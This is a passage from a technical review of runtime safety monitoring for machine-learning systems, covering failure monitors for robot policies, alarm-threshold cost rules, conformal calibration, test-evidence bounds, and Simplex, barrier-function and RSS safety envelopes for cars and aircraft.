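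The theory also has positive results for images, where detection is learnable if the unfamiliar ones have clearly different labels and styles from the familiar ones. This fits the benchmark scores on handwritten digits. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability to let the number of examples needed vary from case to case, and several of the negative results became positive. Neither paper rules out a useful detector for a particular runway camera. But Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect one detector to work everywhere, so developers have to specify which unfamiliar inputs they expect and test against those.

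### Robots that act over time

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a robot folding a cloth makes hundreds of linked decisions. The robot may recover from one odd image, or fail through a series of small errors that each look harmless. Three recent monitors therefore track the robot's *policy*, the model that turns camera images and joint positions into actions, throughout the whole attempt. The policies tested learned mainly from human demonstrations, and most plan a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and then plan again.

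*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether successive plans are consistent. Suppose each plan covers 16 time steps and the robot carries out 8 before planning again. The last 8 steps of the old plan then cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. Because the policy is partly random, Sentinel samples many plans each time, measures the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the shared steps, and adds up these distances during the attempt. A robot that keeps switching between going left and right around an obstacle builds up a high total. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set from successful attempts.

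A robot that consistently does the wrong thing keeps a low total, so Sentinel also sends video of the attempt to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response, whereas an erratic one might knock something over.

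In one test of Sentinel, two simulated robots had to close a box. Changing the box's dimensions cut the policy's success rate from 91 to 41 per cent. With the unfamiliar boxes, Sentinel's consistency check on its own caught 99 per cent of the failures and raised no alarm on 93 per cent of the successes. Three detectors that compared the scene with familiar ones raised a false alarm on every success, an extreme case of the problem that Guérin and colleagues described. The problem does not arise in every task. When the policy had to push a T-shaped block, how closely a scene resembled familiar ones predicted failure fairly well.

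The two parts of Sentinel catch different failures. In tests where the policy failed mostly by making no progress, the consistency check alone caught 44 per cent of failures, and the two parts together caught 93 per cent. Sentinel aims only to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes the same line of work as detecting "impending failures", which is a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 paper.

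*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor designed to warn of failures earlier. FIPER applies random network distillation to the policy's own features to recognise unfamiliar observations, and it measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. It sums each score over a short moving window, so a single strange image has little effect, and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their limits.

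FIPER measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. Suppose half of the sampled actions move the arm 1 cm to the left and half move it 1 cm to the right, because both routes work. The variance is 1 cm² and the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight small intervals between those two points, the variance drops to about 0.33 cm² while the entropy rises to 3 bits. The policy would look more certain by variance in the second case, even though its actions no longer follow clear routes.

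Requiring both signals before raising an alarm prevents many false alarms. FIPER, which requires both, caught 91 per cent of failures but would have interrupted 35 per cent of successful attempts. When Römer and colleagues let either signal trigger the alarm, with the same type of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but would have interrupted 95 per cent of successful attempts. The published figures may somewhat overstate performance, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on the test tasks.

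Sentinel and FIPER assess the robot's observations and plans so far. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that also predicts what a planned action will lead to. One network, trained on successful and failed attempts, turns the current images into a compact description and a risk score. A second network uses that description and the proposed actions to predict the description a few steps later. The method scores the predicted description the same way as a real one, and raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

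The prediction depends on the actions. When Liu and colleagues swapped in actions from another attempt at the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing achieves 50 per cent.) In one set of 75 failures, both networks raised alarms on 41, the predictor alone caught 17, the detector of current risk alone caught 4, and neither caught the other 13.

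| Monitor | Tasks | Compared with | Accuracy | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Simulated: pushing a block, closing a box, covering an object. Real: pushing a chair | Scene similarity, reconstruction error, variance of the policy's output and others | 91% for the box, 95% in 20 attempts with the chair | 14.3 s into failed attempts with unfamiliar boxes, 9.6 s with the chair |
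| FIPER | Simulated: sorting, stacking, pushing a block. Real: folding a rope, pushing a chair | Sentinel's consistency check and three others | 78% (balanced) | 30% of the way through the allowed time |
| ReAP | Simulated: four combinations of policy and task set. Real: folding cloth, stacking plates, picking up cubes | FIPER, Sentinel's consistency check and six others | 80% (balanced), both in simulation and on real robots | 40.5% of the way through simulated attempts, counting a missed failure as 100% |

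The rows come from different tasks and count time differently, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. Liu and colleagues ran ReAP and FIPER on the same attempts, which allows a fairer comparison. With the OpenVLA policy, FIPER was 81 per cent accurate and ReAP 77 per cent. But ReAP raised its alarm earlier, on average 33 per cent of the way through an attempt, compared with 81 per cent for FIPER. With the π0 policy, the two were almost equally accurate and ReAP was again earlier.

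Liu and colleagues also compared the time of each alarm with the moment the failure began, as estimated by a vision-language model. On average, ReAP's alarms came before that moment by 8 per cent of the attempt's length with OpenVLA and 4.5 per cent with π0, while FIPER's came after it by 49 and 18 per cent. These averages cover only the failures that each monitor caught, and the starting moments are approximate. In an attempt of 535 frames, a lead of 8 per cent is about 43 frames. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the fallback works.

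The time a monitor spends computing reduces how far ahead it can warn of a failure. On one graphics processor, a policy took 67 milliseconds to plan its actions. With FIPER or Sentinel's consistency check, planning and monitoring together took about 224 milliseconds, because both methods sample many plans. ReAP's predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's time. ReAP's detector of current risk took 10 milliseconds and did not have to wait for the policy.

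ReAP's main drawback is that its training data must include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and failures can be dangerous or expensive to produce with a real robot. Sentinel and FIPER need only successful attempts. The failures ReAP learns are also specific to particular tasks. Liu and colleagues trained it on seven tasks and tested it on three others, after resetting its alarm limits with successful attempts at the new tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when it was trained on all ten tasks and 66 per cent for random network distillation. A learned monitor therefore has its own validated domain, and a robot that takes on an unfamiliar task may leave the monitor's domain and the policy's at the same time.

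## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a chosen threshold, and that choice trades missed errors against false alarms. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured this trade-off for a monitor that predicts whether a car's object detector has missed a road user ahead. With the threshold set to catch half of the frames that contained a miss, the monitor raised false alarms on 24 per cent of the other frames. Catching 90 per cent of the frames with a miss raised the false alarm rate to 64 per cent, and catching 95 per cent raised it to 76 per cent. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss, so going from 90 to 95 per cent caught about 46 more frames with a miss and added about 600 false alarms, or about 13 for each extra frame caught.

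### The cost rule

Whether 13 false alarms are a fair price for one caught error depends on what each costs. Let p be the probability that the model is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of the fallback. Continuing costs pL on average, so the monitor should raise an alarm when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

Suppose an error is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down. A monitor that slows the car should raise its alarm once p exceeds 0.001. If stopping on the hard shoulder is 50 times as bad as slowing down, the threshold for stopping is 0.05, so a system that can do both needs both thresholds.

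Engineers call this Chow's rule, after work from 1957 and 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for rejecting an output depends on the input. This suits vehicles, since stopping in a tunnel is worse than stopping in an empty car park. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that designers must be able to change the threshold as the stakes change.

The simple rule holds only if the fallback prevents the whole loss from the error. If the alarm comes late and a loss K is already unavoidable, the threshold becomes c/(L − K). With L = 1,000 and c = 5, the monitor should act at p = 0.005 if the fallback prevents the whole loss, but only at p = 0.01 if half of it is already unavoidable.

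A monitor's score is rarely a probability, so developers have to convert it into one. They can group labelled test inputs by score and calculate the share of wrong outputs in each group. The probability of a wrong output may also depend on conditions that the score does not reflect. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) estimates the probability that a self-parking car behaves correctly by combining the model's uncertainty with measurements such as light and fog.

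Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, applied the same reasoning to simulated robot arms whose fallback was to stop, reset and try again. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while. The robot failed in 13.7 per cent of attempts, and the monitor caught 87.9 per cent of those failures. Its alarms came late, so each catch saved time worth only about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot abandoned an attempt that was going to succeed. The savings and the losses balance at a false alarm rate f when

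(1 − 0.137) × f × 1.24 = 0.137 × 0.879 × 0.09,

which gives f ≈ 1 per cent. The actual rate was 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have done better without the monitor. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could have afforded a false alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. These failures cost nothing but time, however, since in every one the robot simply ran out of steps. A monitor that prevents injuries can afford far more false alarms.

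### When the fallback is itself dangerous

For a vehicle, part of the fallback's cost is the risk of a crash. The total risk over a period of driving is then

R = E·m·h₁ + E·(1 − m)·h₂ + F·h₃,

where E is the number of exits from the validated domain, m is the share that the monitor misses, and F is the number of false alarms. The probabilities of a crash after a missed exit, a detected exit and a false alarm are h₁, h₂ and h₃.

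Suppose a fleet leaves its domain 10,000 times in a million hours, with h₁ = 0.05, h₂ = 0.005 and h₃ = 0.001. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of the exits and raises 20,000 false alarms, the expected number of crashes is 50 + 45 + 20 = 115. If a lower threshold halves the misses but raises the number of false alarms to 100,000, the expected number of crashes rises to 25 + 47.5 + 100 = 172.5, because the extra false alarms cause more crashes than the extra detections prevent.

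Each term needs its own evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) separates the claim that a car recognises when it has left its validated domain from the claim that it then completes its minimal risk manoeuvre, and proposes tracking the manoeuvre's success rate in operation. Developers can easily overlook the third term. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) at first treats unnecessary braking as an annoyance, but later acknowledges that it can injure passengers and cause a rear-end collision. In motorway simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of runs. In 38.7 per cent of those runs, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 s immediately afterwards.

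A false alarm can also take away the safest option. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, tested a monitor that rejects unsafe landing zones for a drone in an emergency. If it rejects every candidate, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain, the hazard it removes, was 0.805 when they judged it zone by zone but 0.108 when they judged where the drone would land, because a wrongly rejected zone may have been the only good one.

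### From frames to false alarms per hour

A false alarm rate that looks small per frame can produce too many alarms per hour. A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 1 per cent means 360 false alarms an hour. The system leaves its validated domain much less often than that, so almost every alarm will be false.

An obvious remedy is to require three alarms in a row. If the frames were independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the system would raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours.

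Errors in neighbouring frames often share a cause, so they are not independent. A highly reflective lorry, for example, can cause the same error in every frame until it has passed. Suppose that each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 alarmed frames then form about 72 episodes an hour, averaging five frames each, and 64 per cent of the episodes reach a third frame. A monitor that waits for three alarmed frames in a row would therefore still raise 46 false alarms an hour, more than a thousand times the 0.036 expected if frames were independent. To bring the rate down to 0.036, it would have to wait for 36 alarmed frames in a row. That takes 3.6 s, in which a car at 30 m/s covers 108 m.

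Filtering over time reduces false alarms, but it can also suppress alarms that matter. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, the monitor in *LSRE* (2025) raised false alarms on 8.29 per cent of frames without a filter and 0.98 per cent with one. The emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) relies partly on consecutive urgent scans to avoid needless braking. In simulated crossing traffic, it braked in 1.1 per cent of harmless cases, but in only 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that it could have avoided. That may be acceptable for a last resort, since the main driving system should have dealt with most of those crossings earlier.

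Correlation also makes missed detections more dangerous. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define hazards as patterns of errors over several frames, such as failing to detect oncoming traffic for long enough that the car begins a left turn. In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection frequency did.

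Developers should therefore count events per hour, as *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does. Its monitor predicts when a driving system's planned path will come too close to another road user. The paper counts consecutive alarmed frames as one alarm. With one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor caught between 34 and 54 per cent of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving system. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71 to 84 per cent.

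How much an alarm disrupts operation also depends on how the system responds to it. In a pedestrian-avoidance test by Guerin and colleagues, the monitor wrongly rejected 6.5 per cent of frames. Each simulated run lasted 220 frames, and the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so the car lost 80 per cent of its driving time. The monitor prevented half of the accidents.

### Conformal thresholds

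Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It requires comparable runs, but the frames within a run need not be independent. Developers take n runs in which the system worked properly, record the highest score in each, and sort those scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a share α of runs, they set the threshold to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

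With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If a new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of scores. This limit is per run, so ten-minute runs could produce 0.3 false alarms an hour.

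Römer and colleagues say that using each run's highest score is simple but conservative. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) varies the threshold during a run, so a score that is normal late in a task can still raise an alarm early on.

None of this limits missed failures, because the calculation uses no data from failures. Suppose the threshold is 5, one kind of failure always scores 8, and another always scores 3. The monitor will catch every failure of the first kind and none of the second, and developers cannot tell this from the 99 successful runs. Agia points out that the method also cannot limit false alarms on successful runs in unfamiliar conditions. Developers who have recorded failures can set a limit on misses in a similar way, but it holds only for failures like the recorded ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats missed failures and false alarms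 as separate risks for language models.

The guarantee can weaken even inside the domain. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave make new runs differ from the calibration runs. Adaptive conformal prediction, which *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) applies to unfamiliar inputs, widens its margin after a wrong prediction and narrows it after correct ones. This controls the long-run average error rate, but because the margin widens only after an error, it may widen too late when the system leaves the domain suddenly.

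### Three monitors for the runway detector

Dario and colleagues measured residual hazard and availability cost for the runway detector with three monitors in series. The ODD monitor was the position check described earlier. The OOD monitor computed four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with those of the training images. Both ran before the network did. The model-scope monitor then applied the Outside-the-Box method to each detected runway, with boxes fitted only to correct detections.

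The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data.

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Correct outputs rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.156 | 0.159 | 3.5 |
| OOD | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
| Model scope | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.127 | 0.275 | 3.7 |
| ODD and model scope | 0.127 | 0.203 | 2.7 |
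| OOD and model scope | 0.131 | 0.202 | 2.8 |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 3.2 |

The three monitors together caught about 215 of the 447 wrong outputs and rejected about 690 correct ones. Their combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains, so they mostly caught different errors.

The halved hazard is less impressive than it looks. Together the monitors rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting 41 per cent at random would have cut the residual hazard to about 0.12. Of the outputs that the monitors accepted, 18 per cent were still wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all outputs without monitors. The model-scope monitor was the most selective. The network was wrong on 38 per cent of the images it rejected, against 22 per cent for the ODD monitor and 21 per cent for the OOD monitor. (The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which enforces a rule. The designers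 never claimed that the network works outside the permitted angles, even where it happens to be right.)

The cost rule can also show whether a monitor is worth adding. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two lowered the residual hazard by 0.022 and raised the availability cost by 0.108. On these images, the OOD monitor is worth adding only if acting on a wrong runway position is at least five times as bad as losing a correct one.

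Dario and colleagues then made 15 altered copies of every image, using five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes, and they tested only the other two. A selection of the results shows how differently those two behave:

| Corruption | Residual hazard without monitors | OOD monitor: hazard / availability cost | Model-scope monitor: hazard / availability cost |
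|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Strong brightness | 0.605 | 0.000 / 0.395 | 0.401 / 0.098 |
| Weak noise | 0.319 | 0.000 / 0.679 | 0.280 / 0.114 |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.769 / 0.085 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.326 / 0.108 |

The two monitors reduced the hazard almost equally on the ordinary images, but on noisy images the OOD monitor rejected almost everything. It rejected fewer correct outputs under strong noise than under weak noise only because the network produced fewer of them.

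The model-scope monitor did worse than chance under strong noise, catching 6 per cent of the errors while rejecting 46 per cent of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on corrupted images to its reliance on the network's internal signals, which the corruption also disturbs. Another likely reason is that it examines only runways the network has detected, so it has nothing to check if noise hides the runway completely. Both monitors failed under medium frosted blur. Even together, they left a residual hazard of 0.275.

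Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images, reasoning that such images are rare in practice. But they still conclude that the monitors make the detector unavailable too often for a safety-critical system.

### How much testing supports a claim

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers state a detector's requirements as numbers, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. Showing that a monitor meets a strict limit on misses takes many trials. Suppose it catches all the exits in n independent trials. If its true miss rate were m, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

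m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the alarm misses none of n test exits from the validated domain, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A test of 300 exits without a miss therefore supports a miss rate below 1 per cent, and supporting a rate below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 exits without a miss. A single miss in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms over time. The collision-risk monitor's test data included only 50 minutes of real driving. Even if the monitor had raised no false alarms in that time, the test could have shown only that the rate was below 3.6 an hour. Showing a rate below one an hour takes at least three hours without a false alarm.

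Correlated trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a system made an error on each of 2,212 independent test images and its monitor caught them all, the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate would be 0.14 per cent. But images of the same runway closely resemble each other, and if each of the 79 runways counts as one trial, the bound rises to 3.8 per cent. The appropriate bound is probably somewhere between these two figures.

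The bound also holds only for the kinds of exit in the test, so testing on three hundred fog banks provides no evidence about police roadblocks. To learn how a monitor performs under conditions its developers did not prepare for, testers can withhold whole conditions from development. With the five image corruptions, for example, developers would build the monitor and set its threshold using four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they had withheld each corruption once. The worst of the five results is a better guide to an unforeseen corruption than the average, which could hide a failure like the one on frosted blur.

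Such tests can show that a threshold that looked sound is unreliable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one robot monitor to a false alarm rate of 5 per cent on its development data, but the rate rose to 26.5 per cent on withheld tasks. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At the threshold where the false alarm and miss rates are equal, the error rate averaged 35 per cent on the collection used for calibration and 50 per cent on other collections, which is no better than guessing.

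Developers can only withhold conditions they have thought of, so these tests cannot cover every way the system could leave its validated domain. If developers adjust the monitor after seeing how it handles a withheld condition, that condition is no longer a fair test, and the next test needs a new one.

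## Safety envelopes and backup controllers

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and model errors check a model's inputs or outputs. Another kind of monitor checks whether the system could still reach safety after its next action. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. If a lorry is stationary 30 m ahead, the car will crash unless it can swerve, even though a lorry is a familiar sight. A statue of a cow on the verge may resemble nothing in the training data, but the car can still stop as easily as before.

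This check needs a model of how the system moves, a definition of failure, and a backup action that works, but it doesn't need a list of unusual conditions.

### A backup and a switch

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce *run-time assurance*, which means checking a controller's commands during operation and changing the unsafe ones.

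The idea goes back to the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a high-performance main controller that nobody has fully verified with a backup controller simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the system's state, and a switch gives control to the backup while the backup can still recover the system. In the F-16, the pilot was the main controller, and the roll and pull-up was the backup. In a driverless car, the main controller could be a neural network. Engineers can then update the network without reverifying the backup and the switch, because the safety argument doesn't rely on the network. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent grounds for confidence in the main controller.

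The switch relies on the *recoverable set*, a precise version of the safety envelope. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint at that moment. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the system admissible from then on. If φ(t; x) is the state after t seconds of backup control from state x, and A is the set of admissible states, the recoverable set is

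R = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for all t ≥ 0}.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It is admissible, since it hasn't hit anything, but it is not recoverable. The set also depends on the backup, and one that can brake and steer will usually have a larger recoverable set than one that can only brake. (For a language model agent, the nearest equivalent is whether someone can undo its action.)

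Before each command takes effect, the switch predicts the resulting state. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through; otherwise the backup takes over. The switch needs a margin because it acts only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the main controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. A car approaching a wall at 20 m/s could then cover 2 m and reach 20.2 m/s before the next check, and from that speed it needs 51 m to stop. The backup must therefore take over 53 m from the wall, although the car could stop within 50 m if it braked immediately.

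The switch also needs a rule for returning control. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A switch that returns control as soon as the state is recoverable may alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the brakes and is unpleasant for passengers.

For complex systems, engineers often cannot write down the recoverable set in advance. The system can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state and check that the system would stay safe until it reaches a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. Longer simulations make more states usable, but errors in the model and measurements have more time to build up.

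Run-time checks can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The system stores the last plan that passed the check and follows it if the backup proposes an unsafe one. The backup can therefore be a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes, as in their case study of collision avoidance among F-16s. The safety proof then depends on the check and the model it uses.

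### The aviation standard

Aircraft developers normally have to show that software is safe through evidence from its design and testing. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. It describes an architecture for functions not built to traditional aerospace standards. The architecture's monitor, switch and backup must still meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment requires. The standard also covers how to determine the safe boundaries.

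The 2021 version applies to aircraft systems in general. The earlier title, quoted by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in a paper on the revision, mentioned only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the revision also allows designs that adjust commands gradually instead of switching.

F3269 allows for several backups, for example one to avoid the ground and another to avoid a no-fly zone, and these can conflict. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may enter the no-fly zone while it climbs away from the ground. A single system that considers both threats could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

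*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) raises the more basic objection that deciding when to switch can mean deciding under uncertainty, which may itself require machine learning. Verifying the switch would then be at least as hard as verifying the main controller. Auto GCAS mostly avoids this problem because it gets the height of the ground from a stored terrain map. The objection is stronger for cars, which have no map of where other road users will be.

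### Reachability analysis and barrier functions

*Reachability analysis* works backwards from failure to find every state in which failure has become unavoidable. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once the system has failed. If f(x, a) is the state that follows x after action a, then the value of a state is

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over a of V(f(x, a))}.

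V(x) is the smallest margin the system will have, starting from state x, if it always takes the best available action. If V(x) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent failure. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest recoverable set any backup could achieve.

The standard method computes V on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, a simple car described by two coordinates and a heading needs a million grid points. An aircraft model with eight variables needs 10¹⁶.

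A *control barrier function* avoids the grid if engineers can find a suitable formula. It is a function h(x) that is zero or positive exactly on a set of states that the available controls can keep the system inside. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy the barrier inequality

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. At the boundary, where h = 0, the inequality does not let h fall any further, so the system cannot leave the set. Further inside, h may fall, but no faster than in proportion to the margin that remains. A *safety filter* then selects the permitted action closest to the one that the main controller requested.

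For a car at speed v and distance d from a wall, with maximum braking b, a suitable function is the distance left over after a full stop, h = d − v²/(2b). Working out dh/dt turns the inequality into a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With v = 20 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the filter intervenes gradually, whereas an idealised Simplex switch would wait until the last moment:

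| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Limit from the barrier filter | Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 60 m | Accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² | No intervention |
| 90 m | 40 m | Do not accelerate | No intervention |
| 70 m | 20 m | Brake at 2 m/s² or more | No intervention |
| 50 m | 0 m | Brake at 4 m/s² | Brake at 4 m/s² |

The smoother ride requires earlier intervention. A larger α delays intervention. With α = 2, the car may accelerate until it is 60 m from the wall, but it must then brake more abruptly.

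Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter from the same family that they tested on a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes h as the smallest margin along the way. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's command instead of solving the inequality, and the backup's share is

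λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0,

where β is a positive constant that engineers tune. At the boundary the backup has full control. When βh = 1 it has a share of 37 per cent, and when βh = 3 only 5 per cent.

In September 2024 the team completed all 14 planned tests over five flights. The pilot deliberately flew at the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a *geofence*, a virtual wall around forbidden airspace. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and the geofence every time. The load on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real control system's response was more complicated than the model's. The aircraft bobbed when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, and the filter intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

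The flights are good evidence that the method can work on a real aircraft, but even if the 14 successes were independent, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent. Singletary and colleagues also stress that the guarantee depends on the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

### A following distance and its hidden assumptions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which applies an envelope to traffic, was proposed by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that other cars will never hit it, since a car boxed in on a motorway may have no way to escape. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as breaking safety down into conditions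 that a system can check, with a mathematical proof that a car following the rules avoids collisions.

For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

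With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²,

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 ≈ 40.4 m.

If the gap shrinks below the safe distance, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold.

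If ice halves the rear car's braking to 2 m/s², the safe gap rises to 10.25 + 21²/4 − 25 = 95.5 m. A rear car that keeps the old gap of 40.4 m still follows its rule, but if the front car brakes hard, the rear car hits it at almost 15 m/s (53 km/h). If the ice halves the front car's braking as well, the safe gap is still 70.5 m, and the impact speed is 11 m/s. The proof is still mathematically valid, but its assumption about the rear car's braking is now false.

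An envelope therefore has a validated domain of its own. This one covers only situations in which the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less. Designers could raise B to allow for harder braking by the front car, but if they treat that car as able to stop instantly, the required gap on a dry road grows to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They suggest that regulators set the values, possibly with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. The envelope would then still need a monitor to detect road conditions.

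The distance rule also depends on knowing where the obstacles are. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design whose backup has its own obstacle detector, a geometric lidar algorithm. Its developers proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b are constants of the sensor and the algorithm. If k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect a metre-high obstacle only within 40 m. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² would then have to stay below 18 m/s to be sure of stopping in time, even if it reacted instantly.

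The guarantee assumes working brakes, working sensors and stationary obstacles, though it also holds for obstacles moving away. Bansal and colleagues formally assume that the safety software "operates within its stated validity constraints".

The earlier design treats everything in view as being in the car's own lane, and its only response is a full stop, so a parked car in the next lane can bring the car to a halt. Synergistic Simplex lets the backup use the lane boundaries that the main neural network detects. The backup brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. It can also send the violated limit back to the main planner, which may propose a new action before the backup takes over.

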